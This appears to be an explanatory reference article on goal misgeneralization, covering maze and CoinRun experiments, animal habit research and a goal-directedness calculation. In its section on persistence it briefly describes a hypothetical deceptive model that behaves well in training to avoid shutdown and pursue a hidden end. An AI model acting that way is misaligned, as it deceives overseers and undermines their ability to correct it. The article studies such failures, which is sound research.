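# Goal misgeneralization experiments as evidence that an AI agent's ends persist across environments

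## What a persisting end is, and how it differs from a habit

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than the goal its designers trained it on. Most of the known examples come from small video games and mazes, where researchers control exactly what differs between training and test. For instance, an agent that learned to find cheese in the corner of a maze still goes to the corner after researchers move the cheese.

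Commentators often describe such an agent as having kept a wrong goal, which implies that it pursued the same end before and after the move. An end, or goal, is an outcome that organises an agent's behaviour, so that the agent brings it about by whatever route the situation requires. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers, whatever the outcome. An agent that heads for the corner may have an end, a habit that happens to lead there, or several ends, with its surroundings determining which one it pursues.

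### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and chooses an action. It sometimes receives a reward, a number that the designers have tied to success at the task. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to higher reward.

This process produces a policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In these experiments the policy is nearly always a neural network, and everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts in response to reward. Once researchers freeze the weights for a test, the reward usually no longer influences what the agent does, because most of these agents cannot observe it.

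An episode is one run of the task, and a level is the particular layout used for that run. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a typical setup. Each episode placed the agent in a newly generated maze of eight by eight cells that contained a coloured shape. The agent saw the maze as an image and moved one cell at a time. It received a reward of +1 for reaching the shape and −0.1 for every other step. The episode ended when the agent reached the shape or after 200 steps. New layouts matter because an agent that trains on too few of them tends to memorise a sequence of moves.

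Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those in which researchers test it. The kind that matters most for goal misgeneralization involves a proxy, a feature or outcome that accompanied reward in training but does not always do so later. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this case. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". A maze, or level, is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for reaching the corner earns a cheese reward more than a set amount, C, below the best possible. Distinguishing levels appear with a small probability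 α in training and a larger probability β in deployment.

They then proved a theorem about ordinary training, which maximises average reward but in practice stops within some tolerance ε of the best achievable. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and α is no greater than ε, there is a policy that falls within this tolerance in training but, in deployment, seeks the corner optimally and misses the best cheese reward by more than β times C. It can do well enough in training because levels that would penalise corner-seeking are too rare to lower its average reward by more than ε. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which policies the network and learning algorithm tend to produce, and the proof does not address this.

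### Two definitions and what they leave open

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), one of two papers from that year that fixed the meaning of the term, defines goal misgeneralization as what happens when an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. The intended objective is what the agent was actually rewarded for, and the behavioural objective is what its behaviour appears to aim at. The paper also defines "goal-directed" with a formula that compares how well purposeful agents and mechanical "devices" explain the path an agent took.

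In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) aim for a definition that covers any learning system. They count a model as capable of a task in a given setting if a little tuning is enough to make it perform the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view that behaviour, without any tuning, as performing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. The capability condition, which Langosco and colleagues do not impose, excludes agents that could not have done what the designers wanted.

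Both papers limit what they claim about the inside of the agent. Langosco and colleagues discuss mesa-optimization, the possibility that a trained network itself runs an optimisation process with its own objective, but they state that their work "does not demonstrate or address" it and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. Shah and colleagues draw on the intentional stance, the philosophical strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires when this helps predict its behaviour. Their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue one, so it leaves open whether a goal is a distinct thing in the agent that explains its behaviour or a summary of many lower-level dispositions.

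Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, and they point out that several goals may fit the same behaviour and that no unique objective need emerge. In their examples, the misgeneralized goal fits the agent's behaviour both in training and at test. But a goal can fit the behaviour in both settings even if the behaviour has a different cause in each. A researcher can therefore report a genuine case of goal misgeneralization in which no end persisted from training to test.

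Abdel Sadek and colleagues are similarly careful, writing that a policy may "behave as if" in pursuit of the proxy. They compare goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, in which a network learns to rely on an easy feature that happens to work in training, and say that researchers studying goal misgeneralization emphasise shortcut reward functions over shortcut policies. That emphasis is a choice about how to describe the agent. It takes an experiment to tell whether the agent has learned a shortcut reward function or a shortcut policy, which is close to what psychologists call a habit.

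### The same problem in rats

Psychologists met this difficulty long before anyone trained a neural network to run mazes. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) recounts the dispute between the learning theorists Clark Hull and Edward Tolman. Hull held that reward strengthens a bond between a stimulus and a response, so a rat turns right at a junction because turning right there has led to food before. Tolman held that the rat forms expectations about its surroundings, something like a map, and uses them to reach the food. Either theory can explain why a rat runs straight to the food.

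A cross-maze, which has four arms in the shape of a plus sign, can be used to test whether a rat has learned a turn or a place. During training the rat always starts from the same arm, say the north, and always finds food in the same arm, say the west, so it turns right at the junction. In a single probe trial, the rat then starts from the south arm. If it learned the turn, it goes right again and ends up in the east arm, but if it learned the place, it turns left and returns to the west arm. The room has to contain a variety of visible objects because the rat needs them to work out where it is.

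Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, ran the best-known experiment of this type. Goodman reports that in such probes most rats return to the place after limited training, but most repeat the turn after extensive training. Packard and McGaugh also used an anaesthetic to switch off one of two brain regions, and the effects on place and response learning differed depending on the region. Later research links place learning mainly to the hippocampus and response learning mainly to a part of the striatum. The rat's path looked the same throughout training, although what produced it had changed.

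Even returning to the place does not clearly show that a rat has an end. An earlier version of the test, by Blodgett and McCutchan, used one reflective disc as the only landmark and moved it to the other side of the room for the probe. Most of their rats ignored the disc and repeated the turn. Goodman observes that a rat that did follow the disc might only have learned to run toward it, which would also be a stimulus-response habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of the neuroscience, notes that running through a maze may instead be Pavlovian approach, in which stimuli associated with reward attract the animal whether or not its action produces the outcome.

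Partly for this reason, researchers turned to a test without navigation. Outcome devaluation makes an outcome worthless and checks whether the behaviour that produced it stops. The classic experiment appears in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), and *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises its design. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then repeatedly ate pellets and received an injection that made them ill, until they ate fewer pellets. A control group had the pellets and the illness separately. Finally, both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered pellets.

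The rats with the aversion pressed less. Because the pellets were withheld at this last stage, no rat ever pressed the lever and got something nasty for it. The drop in pressing therefore has to come from combining two pieces of knowledge, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are now bad. But Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that after long enough training, rats may keep pressing for a pellet they would refuse if offered it, which is the standard sign of a habit.

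Repetition alone does not determine whether an action becomes a habit. In one of the experiments that Bouton reviews, rats pressed a lever during a 30-second tone and were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas other procedures can create a habit in about 360 presses. Only half of the tones in those sessions brought food, and a habit did form when every tone brought food. Bouton also finds that habits depend more on their context than goal-directed actions do, and weaken when the rat moves to a different chamber. In rats, then, an action's persistence in new surroundings is slight evidence that it is not a habit. The same may not hold for neural networks, which learn by a different rule.

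Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues recently criticised devaluation as a definition of habit in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*. They object that it identifies habits by a null result. When the animal does not change its behaviour, researchers infer a stimulus-response link that they have not observed. A confused animal, an animal that had not learned the task, or an experiment with too few subjects would give the same result. *Stimulus control of habits* comes closer to a positive test. The experimenters trained two responses, each to a different signal, with the same food for both. They showed that each signal prompted its own response and that devaluing the food made no difference.

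A computer simulation in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) is harder to reconcile with the traditional inference. The simulated animal has no habits. It chooses every action by working out the consequences, but it sorts its experiences into contexts and learns separately about each. It presses the lever less if the illness occurs in the same context as the lever training, but as much as the controls do if the illness occurs in a different context, because what it learned about the food there does not enter its calculations about the lever. It can keep pressing this much and still refuse the food when offered it directly. Researchers had taken such a refusal as proof that the aversion had worked and that only habit could explain the pressing.

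Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many people whom earlier studies had classed as habitual still wanted the snack that the experimenters had tried to make disgusting. They replaced food with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most of the 107 participants they analysed behaved in a goal-directed way, and apparent habits were more common among those for whom the devaluation had worked less well.

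The cross-maze test is fairly easy to adapt to artificial agents, because researchers can change the start or the layout and watch where the agent goes. The devaluation test is harder to adapt. A rat learns between training and test that the pellet is bad, but a network with frozen weights can register that an outcome has lost its value only if the change appears in its observations. We therefore learn less from an agent that keeps collecting something useless than from a rat that does the same. Researchers could retrain the network until it avoids the outcome, but this would alter the policy they meant to examine.

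### Four readings of a misgeneralizing agent

The animal work suggests four possible explanations for why an agent goes to the wrong target. It may have a fixed action tendency, such as moving right whenever it can. It may have learned to approach a cue, a visible feature that went with reward. It may have context-dependent ends, meaning that one policy contains several ends and features of the situation determine which one it pursues. Or it may hold one end across contexts, which is what people usually mean when they say an agent has kept its goal.

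Suppose that an agent has trained on mazes where the reward always lay in the upper right corner, next to a visible marker. Researchers can then build a maze in which the way to the corner leads down and left for a stretch, or shift the marker elsewhere, or alter something with no bearing on the corner, such as the size of the maze. The readings predict different results:

| Reading | The route needs a detour | The marker moves | The maze changes size |
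|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action tendency | Keeps pushing up and right, and gets stuck | Ignores the marker | Makes the same moves as before |
| Trained approach to a cue | Succeeds only on the kinds of route that training covered | Follows the marker | Follows the marker |
| Several ends selected by context | Finds the way | Goes to whichever target the context favours | May switch to another target and pursue it just as skilfully |
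| One end across contexts (here, the corner) | Finds the way | Goes to the corner | Goes to the corner |

The detour is needed because changing only the starting point, which is enough to test the rat, is too weak a test here. An agent that always pushes up and right will reach the upper right corner from almost anywhere.

Cue approach and a single end are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. An agent whose end was to reach the marker would follow the marker around, just as an agent trained to approach the cue would. The two would differ on unfamiliar detours, or when the marker dropped out of view on the way. But an agent that sees the whole maze in every image never loses sight of the marker, and it may have already met most kinds of detour in years of simulated practice on thousands of layouts. In such mazes, well-trained cue approach and an end can produce the same paths.

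Animals offer a partial precedent for ends that depend on context. Watson and colleagues cite work in which mice pressed the same lever for the same pellet, in a goal-directed way in one context and out of habit in another. Context determined how the mice's behaviour was controlled, and in an artificial agent it might equally determine which end the agent pursues. An agent with several ends looks like an agent with one if researchers test it only in contexts that favour the same end. Evidence for a single end therefore has to come from a range of contexts, including some where the researchers had reason to expect the agent to pursue something else.

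### What persists, and for how long

"Persistence" can refer to four different things in these experiments. The first is within-episode flexibility, where an agent may reach the same outcome by different routes when obstacles or starting points change. The second is persistence between levels, where an agent may pursue the same outcome in new levels from the same source as its training levels. Training directly rewards this second kind, so a competent agent will nearly always show it. We can learn little about proxies from it, because the proxy and the intended objective still coincide in those levels.

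A persisting end and a habit lead to different behaviour under distribution shift. Langosco and colleagues ran nearly all their tests zero-shot, meaning that the agent had no training in the altered environment. In these tests the policy is the same function as before, and only its inputs have changed. How best to describe the resulting behaviour is an open question.

Further training with a new reward, by contrast, changes the agent's weights, so whatever survives it has persisted despite pressure to change. Brown and Young found that preferences for features of an agent's first target persisted after training on a second one, even when the second target lacked those features.

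Arguments that an AI system might scheme, behaving well under supervision to get its way later, usually assume that the system has an end that outlasts a single episode. Shah and colleagues' hypothetical "deceptive model", for example, performs its task as intended during training because it knows that it may otherwise be shut down and fail to achieve its real end.

The agents in these experiments are far simpler than that. Those of Langosco and colleagues are feedforward networks without memory, which choose each move from the current image alone. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained on the game CoinRun includes an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next. Another of their agents, which chops trees in a never-ending environment, keeps learning while it acts and has no episodes. In the usual test, however, the weights are frozen, and they are the only thing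 that carries over from one episode to the next. A memoryless agent that walks fifty steps to a corner works out its direction anew from each image. It can still have an end as defined above, because the definition concerns only outcomes and routes. But any end it keeps must consist in a regularity in how its network turns images into moves, and researchers can find the limits of that end only by varying the images.

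## A gridworld calculation that separates goal-directed paths from memorised ones

Langosco and colleagues decide whether a path is goal-directed using a test that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) introduced in *Agents and Devices*. The test takes only the path, meaning the sequence of positions and moves, and compares two explanations of it. Either the path came from a system pursuing some reward, or it came from one that merely reacted to its surroundings. The result is a probability, which is more exact than an onlooker's impression that an agent "wants" to reach a corner.

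### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues start from the idea that an observer can describe any physical system as a device or as an agent. Describing it as a device means listing an output for each input, while describing it as an agent means stating what it optimises, from which the observer must work out its moves.

One of their examples is the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which includes a network that can pick a move without looking ahead. Described as a device, this network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. "It wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description, which is a strong reason to describe the network as an agent even though it only reacts. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

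Write τ for the path, R for a reward function and d for a device. Before seeing the path, the observer gives every candidate a weight η, called its prior. The two explanations then give the path these probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first is a weighted average, over all the candidate reward functions, of how probable the path would be if an agent were pursuing that reward. The second is the same kind of average over policies that the observer describes without any reward. If the observer considers agents and devices equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the path came from an agent:

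p(agt | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Langosco and colleagues formally define a policy's goal as misgeneralized if the policy earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over the paths it takes there.

### Candidate goals and candidate devices

Langosco and colleagues computed both averages for a 20-by-20 grid with walls, where the only moves are up, down, left and right. They used one candidate reward function for each accessible square, which gives a reward of 1 on that square and 0 everywhere else. They added one more for the intended goal, which in some runs moves to a random square. They weighted all the candidates equally.

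To allow for imperfect agents, the calculation also assumes that an agent makes a best move toward its target with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and it averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. The devices are much more limited, because each observes only the type of cell in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal). All such devices have equal weight.

A small example shows why a direct path strongly favours the agent explanation. Take a path of 15 steps in which each step is the only best move toward a certain square. Averaged over ε, an agent with that target takes exactly this path with probability 1/16. If there are 400 equally likely targets, the probability that the agent has this target and takes this path is 1/6,400. A walker that chose every move at random would take the path with probability (1/4)^15, or about one in a billion. The path is therefore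 more than 100,000 times as likely under the agent explanation, even though the observer did not know the target beforehand. The ratio may be larger still, because agents targeting squares further along the same route could also take this path, which adds to its probability.

### Four kinds of path

The paths did not come from trained networks. Langosco and colleagues generated them by rule, after fixing a start square s and a goal square g:

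- *In-distribution.* The goal is at g, and the path is the shortest route to g from a random square.
- *Goal misgeneralization.* The goal moves to a random square, but the path still takes the shortest route to g. The rule imitates what the trained maze agents did.
- *Capability failure.* The goal is at g, but the path starts from a random square and moves at random for 50 steps. If it ever crosses the shortest route from s to g, it follows that route to the end. The rule imitates a policy that has memorised one route and is lost anywhere else.
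- *Robust.* The goal moves to a random square, and the path takes the shortest route to it.

The results are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a lower figure means a better explanation:

| Kind of path | Agent, −log p_agt(τ) | Device, −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
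| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column depends only on the difference between the other two. If a is the agent figure and b is the device figure, the probability of an agent is 1 / (1 + e^(a − b)). For the in-distribution path, a − b is −15.1, and e^−15.1 is about 3 in 10 million, so the probability of an agent is about 0.9999997, truncated to 0.9999 in the table.

For the capability failure, a − b is 3, so the formula gives 0.047, but the table lists 0.0674. Rounding can explain the gap, because 0.0674 requires a − b to be 2.63, and two numbers that round to 72 and 69 can differ by anything from 2 to 4.

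The probability of an agent is the same in three of the rows, so it does not distinguish misgeneralization from success. The first two rules both produce paths by taking the shortest route from a random square to g. They differ only in whether the goal is still at g, and the low reward marks the second as a failure.

The capability failure is also weaker evidence about memorised behaviour than its description suggests. Fifty random moves have a probability of (1/4)^50, whose negative natural logarithm is 69.3, so the devices explained this path about as well as chance would. They may have done no better on the other paths, since chance would give 20.8 and 30.5 for paths of 15 and 22 steps, which are plausible lengths on a grid of this size. If so, the calculation separated direct routes from noise but hardly tested whether a direct route could come from habit.

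Orseau and colleagues had tested devices more fairly. Their devices reacted to the cell ahead and to their own last move, which allows for about 10^14 different fixed rules. When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, the device figure was 18.01 and the agent figure was 37.48. When it went straight ahead and turned at each wall, the figures were 20.09 and 45.55. A simple reaction explains this second path much better than a goal does, even though the system could be described as wanting to avoid walls. For 100 random moves, the figures were 141.64 for devices and 144.11 for agents, which makes the probability of an agent 0.08, close to the figure for the capability failure above.

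These results show that the method can recognise a habit if it is simple and among the candidate devices. But a table that listed the right move toward g for every square would produce the same paths as an agent with g as its end, so no score based on those paths could distinguish the two.

### One goal for every path, or a new one each time

The test scores each path separately and sums over reward functions within each score, so a different reward function can explain each path. An agent might walk straight to the upper right corner in one maze, to the lower left corner in another and to the middle of a third. Each path would get a high probability of coming from an agent, so the average probability would also be high. If the agent missed the intended goal each time, the definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, even though no single target square explains all three paths.

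Orseau and colleagues met a similar problem within a single path, in an example where the system heads for one balloon and then turns toward another. With one fixed goal, the agent figure was 92.14, worse than the device figure of 64.49. When they let the goal change along the way, the agent figure fell to 30.30. Whether the system was better described as an agent or a device therefore depended on whether they allowed the agent more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues left this option out. Even if they had included it, it covers only changes during a path, and persistence across environments requires a comparison between paths.

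Such a comparison needs only a small change to the formula. The following extension is this reference's own illustration and comes from neither paper. Suppose that an observer has one path τ_i from each of several environments. The probability of all the paths together is then

- with one shared goal: Σ_R η(R) Π_i p(τ_i | R)
- with separate goals: Π_i Σ_R η(R) p(τ_i | R)

where Π_i means multiplying over the environments. In the first line the observer picks a reward function once and uses it for every path, and in the second the observer picks again for each path.

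Suppose an agent's target is equally likely to be any of 100 squares, the agent almost always reaches it, and we count only the last square of each path. The agent ends at the upper right corner in three different mazes. If it has the same target in all three, the probability of this is about 1/100, because a target in the corner accounts for all three endings. If its target is chosen separately for each maze, the probability is about 1/100 per maze, or one in a million for all three. The three endings are therefore about 10,000 times as likely with a shared goal as with separate goals.

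The size of this factor depends on how reliably the agent reaches its target. Suppose it does so 99% of the time and otherwise ends at a random other square. Three matching endings then favour a shared goal by about 9,700 to 1. If only two endings match, the evidence supports the two hypotheses almost equally, because the third ending counts against a shared goal about as strongly as the match counts for it.

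"Separate goals" is also a weak alternative to test against, because hardly anyone believes that an agent draws a new target at random in every maze. A more plausible one is a policy with two ends, where something about the maze determines which one it pursues. If each end is equally likely to be any of the 100 squares, and each maze is equally likely to bring out either end, the probability of three endings at the corner is about 1 in 390, roughly a quarter of the probability with a single end. Three mazes are therefore only weak evidence against context-dependent ends.

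### A habit that predicts the same endings

In ordinary mazes, where the way to the corner leads up and right, an agent with a fixed tendency to push up and right also ends there every time. If its rule is one of 100 equally likely rules, the three endings have a probability of 1/100, exactly as they do with a shared end:

| Hypothesis | Probability of three endings at the corner |
|---|---|
| One end in all three mazes | 1 in 100 |
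| A separate end in each maze | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two ends, selected by context | about 1 in 390 |
| A fixed rule, "go up and right" | 1 in 100 |

The factor of 10,000 is therefore evidence against separate ends but not against the habit. A thousand more mazes of the same kind would not change this, because the habit and a single persistent end predict every ending equally well.

A fourth maze can separate the two, which even a thousand ordinary mazes could not, if the way to the corner first leads down and left. Suppose an agent with the corner as its end reaches it 99% of the time in this maze, while one that pushes up and right gets there by accident 1% of the time. Reaching the corner then multiplies the odds in favour of an end over a habit by 99, and getting stuck divides them by 99.

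Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general result about choosing environments to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. Many reward functions usually fit what an agent does in one environment. Some differ only in scale or by a constant, which never affects behaviour. Others would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, an ambiguity Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability. An experimenter who can freely design how actions lead from one state to another can eliminate this ambiguity with a small number of environments, each of which rules out some of the remaining candidates.

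The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally and has the same reward function in every environment. In goal misgeneralization, the second assumption is the one in dispute. The method can still provide a check, because if no reward function fits the behaviour in all the environments, the agent was not optimising the same one throughout. The exception is a reward function that gives the same reward everywhere, which makes every action equally good and so fits any behaviour in any number of environments.

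A later paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), leaves the same gap. It scores a policy by how much better than chance one can predict its actions by assuming that it optimises some goal. A mouse choosing between left and right scores 0.69 if it always goes to the cheese and 0.19 if it goes there 80% of the time. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a gridworld with one to four goal squares. With more goal squares, the policies' scores for the true goal fell, but their scores for the best-fitting goal stayed higher. Each policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it aimed only at those. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the scores apply only to the situations in which they observed the policy. They suggest that a true goal might be one that keeps predicting behaviour after a distribution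 shift, but leave this to future work.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well an AI system's past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment. The paper assumes that the system acts as if it were maximising expected reward according to some model of the world. In its main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Two different world models fit everything the system has done so far, but they would lead it to choose opposite treatments for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range of possible models. If the system has instead learned a proxy for the intended reward, and the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, its past behaviour places no limit on what it will do in a new environment.

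### Priors and larger environments

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that defining a useful prior over objectives is generally hard. In the gridworld, one candidate objective per square was a natural choice. In a video game, candidates might include the coin, the wall behind it, the right-hand end of the level or any object of a certain colour, and there is no obvious way to list or weight them. The prior over devices matters just as much. If it leaves out a rule like "go up and right", a path that follows this rule may count as goal-directed only because the devices it does include fit the path badly.

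Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong for the narrower question of whether an agent's end persists. Observers with different priors can still agree on a maze in which two hypotheses predict different outcomes, and the outcome will shift all their beliefs toward the same hypothesis.

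Computation also limits the method, because scoring a path requires working out the best moves for every candidate reward function. This is easy on 400 squares but quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. Langosco and colleagues mention that training a network on each candidate reward and recording where it goes would model the agent more realistically, but this is also intractable in practice. They add that the division into agents and devices does not suit systems made up of several agents.

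In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried a method that needs less computation: they trained a classifier to distinguish policies that are close to optimal for some randomly drawn reward from policies drawn at random. The classifier worked in small artificial environments, but they judged the results inconclusive when they used a similar one on new kinds of policy in a simple taxi game.

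Langosco and colleagues computed the mixtures only for the scripted gridworld paths. For their trained agents, they hypothesised a behavioural objective based on where the agents went, and note that other objectives might explain the same behaviour.

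## CoinRun: the agent that runs past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character runs and jumps toward a coin. In the original version, the character starts at the far left of a level and the coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can produce as many levels as they like.

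The player can move left or right, jump, jump left or right, go down, or do nothing. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) trained an imitator on the play of experts, who moved left less often than they took most other actions. A good player rarely needs to move left, so it is hard to tell what a trained agent is aiming at when it runs right.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that limits how much the policy changes after each batch of play. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, they generated levels with the coin in a random place that the character could reach.

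In the test levels, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It took the coin mainly when it happened to run or jump into it. Shah and colleagues published videos of their own version, in which the agent reaches the end without the coin and the episode times out with no reward.

The result held across different networks and training methods. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm, a network with memory and ten separate training runs. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the work, reports that a network other researchers had already trained and published also ran past the coin.

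Training on more levels of the same kind did not help either. Shah and colleagues used nearly 100 million training levels, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues. The layouts varied widely, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent earned no extra reward for distinguishing the two.

### A few levels with the coin elsewhere

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. As that share rose, the agents less often missed the coin and reached the end in the test levels, and a share of 2% already brought a large improvement. The commenter adamShimi estimated from the chart in jbkjr and Langosco's post that 2% cut these failures to about a third.

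Even 2% amounts to at least 4,000 episodes, since no episode lasts more than 1,000 steps and 200 million steps therefore contain at least 200,000 episodes. In each of those 4,000, an agent that ran past the coin would have reached the end and received no reward.

Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level. Its position varied in steps of 10% of the level's length, so it could lie 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. About two thirds of the training levels had the coin short of the end, far more than 2%. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the test levels, including the first four fifths, where it had never seen a coin during training.

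### Why running right survives training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' general explanation is that a proxy can survive training when training rarely penalises it. They use the term proxy-distinguishing distribution shift for the change described earlier, from a small share α of distinguishing levels in training to a larger share β in deployment. In CoinRun, the intended objective is to reach the coin and the proxy is to reach the right-hand end. In the original experiment, α was zero and most test levels were distinguishing.

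The proof of their first theorem, which covers ordinary training, bounds the reward a proxy-seeking policy loses. The policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most the whole reward on the others, so if rewards run from 0 to 1, its average loss is at most α.

Suppose that the coin is away from the far right end in 2% of CoinRun levels, and that a perfect player would earn 10 in every level. An agent that always goes right loses at most 10 in each of those levels, so its average loss is at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and it still earns at least 9.8 out of 10 on average. The actual loss would be smaller, because an agent running right hits some coins by accident. If it hit 59% of the misplaced coins, as another group measured for a similar agent, the loss would be 0.02 × 10 × 0.41, or about 0.08.

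In CoinRun this small loss was evidently enough to change what most agents did. That is consistent with the theorem, which does not predict which policy training will find.

The second theorem is about a different training method, called minimax expected regret. Regret is how much less a policy earns in a level than the best policy would. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize that maximum regret. For an agent that always runs right, the adversary would choose levels with the coin on a ledge that the agent passes by. The agent's average loss would then be close to 10 instead of 0.2.

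By the theorem, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward in deployment is within ε of the best possible, no matter how common distinguishing levels are there. This is because a policy that observes the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the deployment mix.

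The guarantee requires an adversary that can produce the levels that matter. It is also weaker when the agent cannot see the whole level, as in CoinRun, where each image shows only the area around the character. No policy can then be perfect on every level, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the bound.

The experiments used three small gridworlds rather than CoinRun. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in a corner. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and in the third, the mouse opens chests with keys. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with further tests at 0% and 100%. The regret-based methods kept a store of levels, estimated the agent's regret on each, and replayed the levels with the highest estimates. The more advanced method also made small edits to the stored levels.

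With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. The more advanced method generalized well at every share above zero when it could calculate regret exactly, and even at zero when its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. But exact regret is rarely available in practice. When the method estimated regret from the best reward the agent had ever obtained in a level, it did worse than ordinary training in the key task, where agents seldom got a high reward by chance.

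These results also suggest that 2% is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares in CoinRun, so the threshold there could be lower. The proxy's visibility seems to matter. In the main version of the dish task, the agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When it marked each once, ordinary training worked much better with rare distinguishing levels. Longer training helped a little. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing in the dish task after 200 million steps, but with even fewer it still misgeneralized after 1.5 billion.

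This explains why running right can persist, but not whether it is an end or a habit. The lost reward depends only on where the agent goes, so a policy that aims for the end of the level loses as much as one that moves right out of habit if both take the same path.

### How much the coin still matters

CoinRun agents apparently still responded to the coin somewhat, even when every training level had it at the end. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, and their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline predicted.

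The coin may attract the agent less than the comparison suggests. The failure count includes only episodes in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end, so it excludes those in which the agent dies or gets stuck on the way. A coin in an unfamiliar place might also change the agent's moves without attracting it, because every move depends on the whole image.

Shah and colleagues made a more direct comparison and found no evidence that the agents were drawn to the coin. They took agents trained with the coin at the end of the level and tested them with the coin misplaced, first visible and then invisible. The agents earned nearly identical rewards in both tests, which suggests that they hit the coin only by chance.

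In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a retrained agent with a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. Over 50,000 test levels, the agent took the coin in 59.13% and the program in 55.50%. With so many levels, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. But the agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the gap to this longer survival. When they watched the agent play, it did not seek out the coin.

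Their figures also show that the number of coins an agent collects is weak evidence of its aim, since a program that ignores the screen collects more than half of them. The agent's path is better evidence, especially when the agent passes close to a coin without turning toward it.

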